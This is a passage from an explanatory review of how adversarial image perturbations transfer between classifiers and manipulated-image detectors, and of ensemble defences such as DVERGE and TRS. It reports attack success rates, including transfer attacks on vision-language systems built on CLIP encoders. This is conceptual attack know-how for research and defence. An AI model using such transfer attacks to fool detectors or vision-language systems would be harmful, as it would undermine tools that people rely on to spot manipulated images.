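In 750 of the 870 matched comparisons behind the pretraining row, the two classifiers have different backbones, so they cannot have started from the same weights. Most of the effect must therefore come from features that different backbones learn from the same pretraining task and images. Mamede and colleagues conclude that later training does not erase sensitivities that a network acquires in pretraining.

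The ranking depends on the attack. The researchers suggest that AutoAttack exploits details of the decision boundary shared by networks with the same backbone, and that CW-EOT exploits features learned from the same data. That would fit the finding that attacks transfer better when they average over altered copies of an image. But the researchers did not measure features or gradients, and they trained each detector only once. A detector also has only one possible wrong answer for a manipulated image, so a successful transfer reveals little about which feature was responsible.

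Choosing an unusual backbone or private training data would not be enough to protect a detector. A single source fooled the average target on 7.2% of images with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT. The figure rose to 64.5% when the researchers counted an image as vulnerable if an attack worked from any source that shared neither the target's backbone nor its complete set of manipulated training images. If ten sources each fool a target on a different tenth of the images, the average success rate is 10% but every image is vulnerable. The 64.5% is an upper limit for a real attacker, who would have to find out which source works on each image.

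Further training can sometimes protect a model from attacks made on the public network it started from. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested systems in which a language model answers questions about a picture using the output of an image encoder. They replaced CLIP's original encoder with one of three adversarially trained versions (FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP) and changed nothing else. At 4/255, attacks on the original encoder succeeded 35.0% of the time on the system that used it, but at most 0.6% of the time on the others. Attacks on FARE succeeded 13.8% of the time on FARE, 11.6% on SimCLIP and 7.0% on TeCoA. Adversarial training thus removed most of the weaknesses that attacks on the original encoder exploit, but the retrained encoders shared most of their remaining weaknesses. This could be because they started from the same encoder or because they were trained in similar ways, and the experiment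 does not separate the two explanations.

### Training networks to have different weaknesses

An ensemble's designers can try to give each member different fragile features instead of removing such features. An attack on one member should then fail on the others, and the ensemble may still classify the image correctly. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by training each member on attacks against the rest.

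Take a picture $x_s$ of a dog and another picture $x$ of a cat. For member $j$, the method looks for an image $z$ that is almost identical to the dog but produces the cat's activations $f_j(x)$ in a randomly chosen layer:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_{z}\; \lVert f_j(z) - f_j(x)\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z - x_s\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The result contains the faint pattern that member $j$ treats as evidence for "cat". Every other member $i$ then learns to label this image "dog", the class $y_s$ of the visible picture, by minimising

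$$\sum_{j\ne i} L_i(x'_j,\, y_s),$$

averaged over many pairs of pictures. The members take turns, so each adapts as the others change. As Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, set out, the original formula also included a loss on unaltered images. Yang and colleagues dropped it in practice because the altered images are already close to ordinary ones.

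Ordinary adversarial training trains a network on attacks against itself, which discourages it from using any fragile feature, meaning one that a perturbation within the allowed budget can change. DVERGE discourages each member of an ensemble from using only the fragile features that the other members use, so a member can keep fragile features of its own and the accuracy they provide.

When three small ResNets were trained together on CIFAR-10 with DVERGE, attacks with a budget of about 8/255 transferred between members only 3% to 6% of the time. The rate was 60% to 70% with ADP, an earlier method that makes members give different scores to wrong classes. With another method, GAL, which pushes the members' gradients apart, more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of the three networks. DVERGE's low rate does not prove that the members have different features, because its training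 objective is nearly the same as the transfer rate.

GAL's result raises the question of why different gradients were not enough. *TRS* shows that two decision boundaries can lie very close together even if the networks' gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. Call a network β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance. An attack of size ε at right angles to the target's gradient has no effect on the target's loss at first, but as the gradient turns, the loss can still rise by up to

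$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2 .$$

Doubling the size of the attack quadruples this limit. The method therefore penalises both similar gradients and rough losses. Smoothness extends the relation between the gradients at the original image to the region around it, so an attack transfers more reliably if the gradients agree and fails more reliably if they are at right angles. This is why smoothness helps prevent transfer here, although smoother sources usually transfer better.

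On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *TRS* reports greater robustness to direct attacks than six earlier ensemble methods, including DVERGE. Such advantages do not always hold under stronger tests. Yang and colleagues note that ADP's ensembles remained highly vulnerable to attacks that other researchers designed specifically against them. In 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues still listed diversity of vulnerabilities as a goal for future defences.

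A simpler way to get varied models is to choose different architectures. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 ImageNet architectures and found that changing the architecture affected attack transfer more than changing the starting weights or training settings did. The study defines similarity by attack transfer, so it shows which networks to combine but not which features distinguish them.

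### Accuracy and the limit set by the data

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Defense That Attacks*, the eight adversarially trained targets were on average 14 points less accurate on these images than their ordinary counterparts. A DVERGE ensemble is about as accurate as an ordinary one, but its members are still easy to fool directly, as is the whole ensemble when the attacker has full access to it. Yang and colleagues also combined the two methods. The combination was more accurate on ordinary images and more resistant to transferred attacks than adversarial training alone, but weaker against large direct attacks. They attribute this weakness to limited capacity, since a network that learns more fragile features has less room for robust ones.

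The classifiers with private features show why diversity can give an ensemble only limited protection. As before, every feature has the value 0.4 and every score is 1.2, and the ensemble averages its members' scores. If each member computes three times its own private feature, the smallest attack that fools an ensemble of $n$ members has size $0.4\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.8 for four members and 1.6 for sixteen. If each member instead gives weight 1 to a shared feature and weight 2 to its own, as in the earlier example with several sources, the size never exceeds 1.2 however many members there are, because lowering the shared feature by 1.2 fools them all.

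To raise that ceiling, the members would have to rely less on the shared feature, and the data may not contain sixteen separate features that are equally predictive. *TRS* proves a lower limit on the transfer rate that subtracts, among other terms, the sum of the two networks' error rates. Error rates of 5% and 10% lower the guaranteed rate by 15 percentage points, so more accurate networks have a higher guaranteed rate of transfer if everything else stays the same. The other terms can make the guarantee too weak to be useful for real networks. In the digit example from Tramèr and colleagues, however, all four models relied to some extent on the difference between the average three and the average seven. An ensemble that didn't use that difference would give up a feature that helps every member tell the digits apart.
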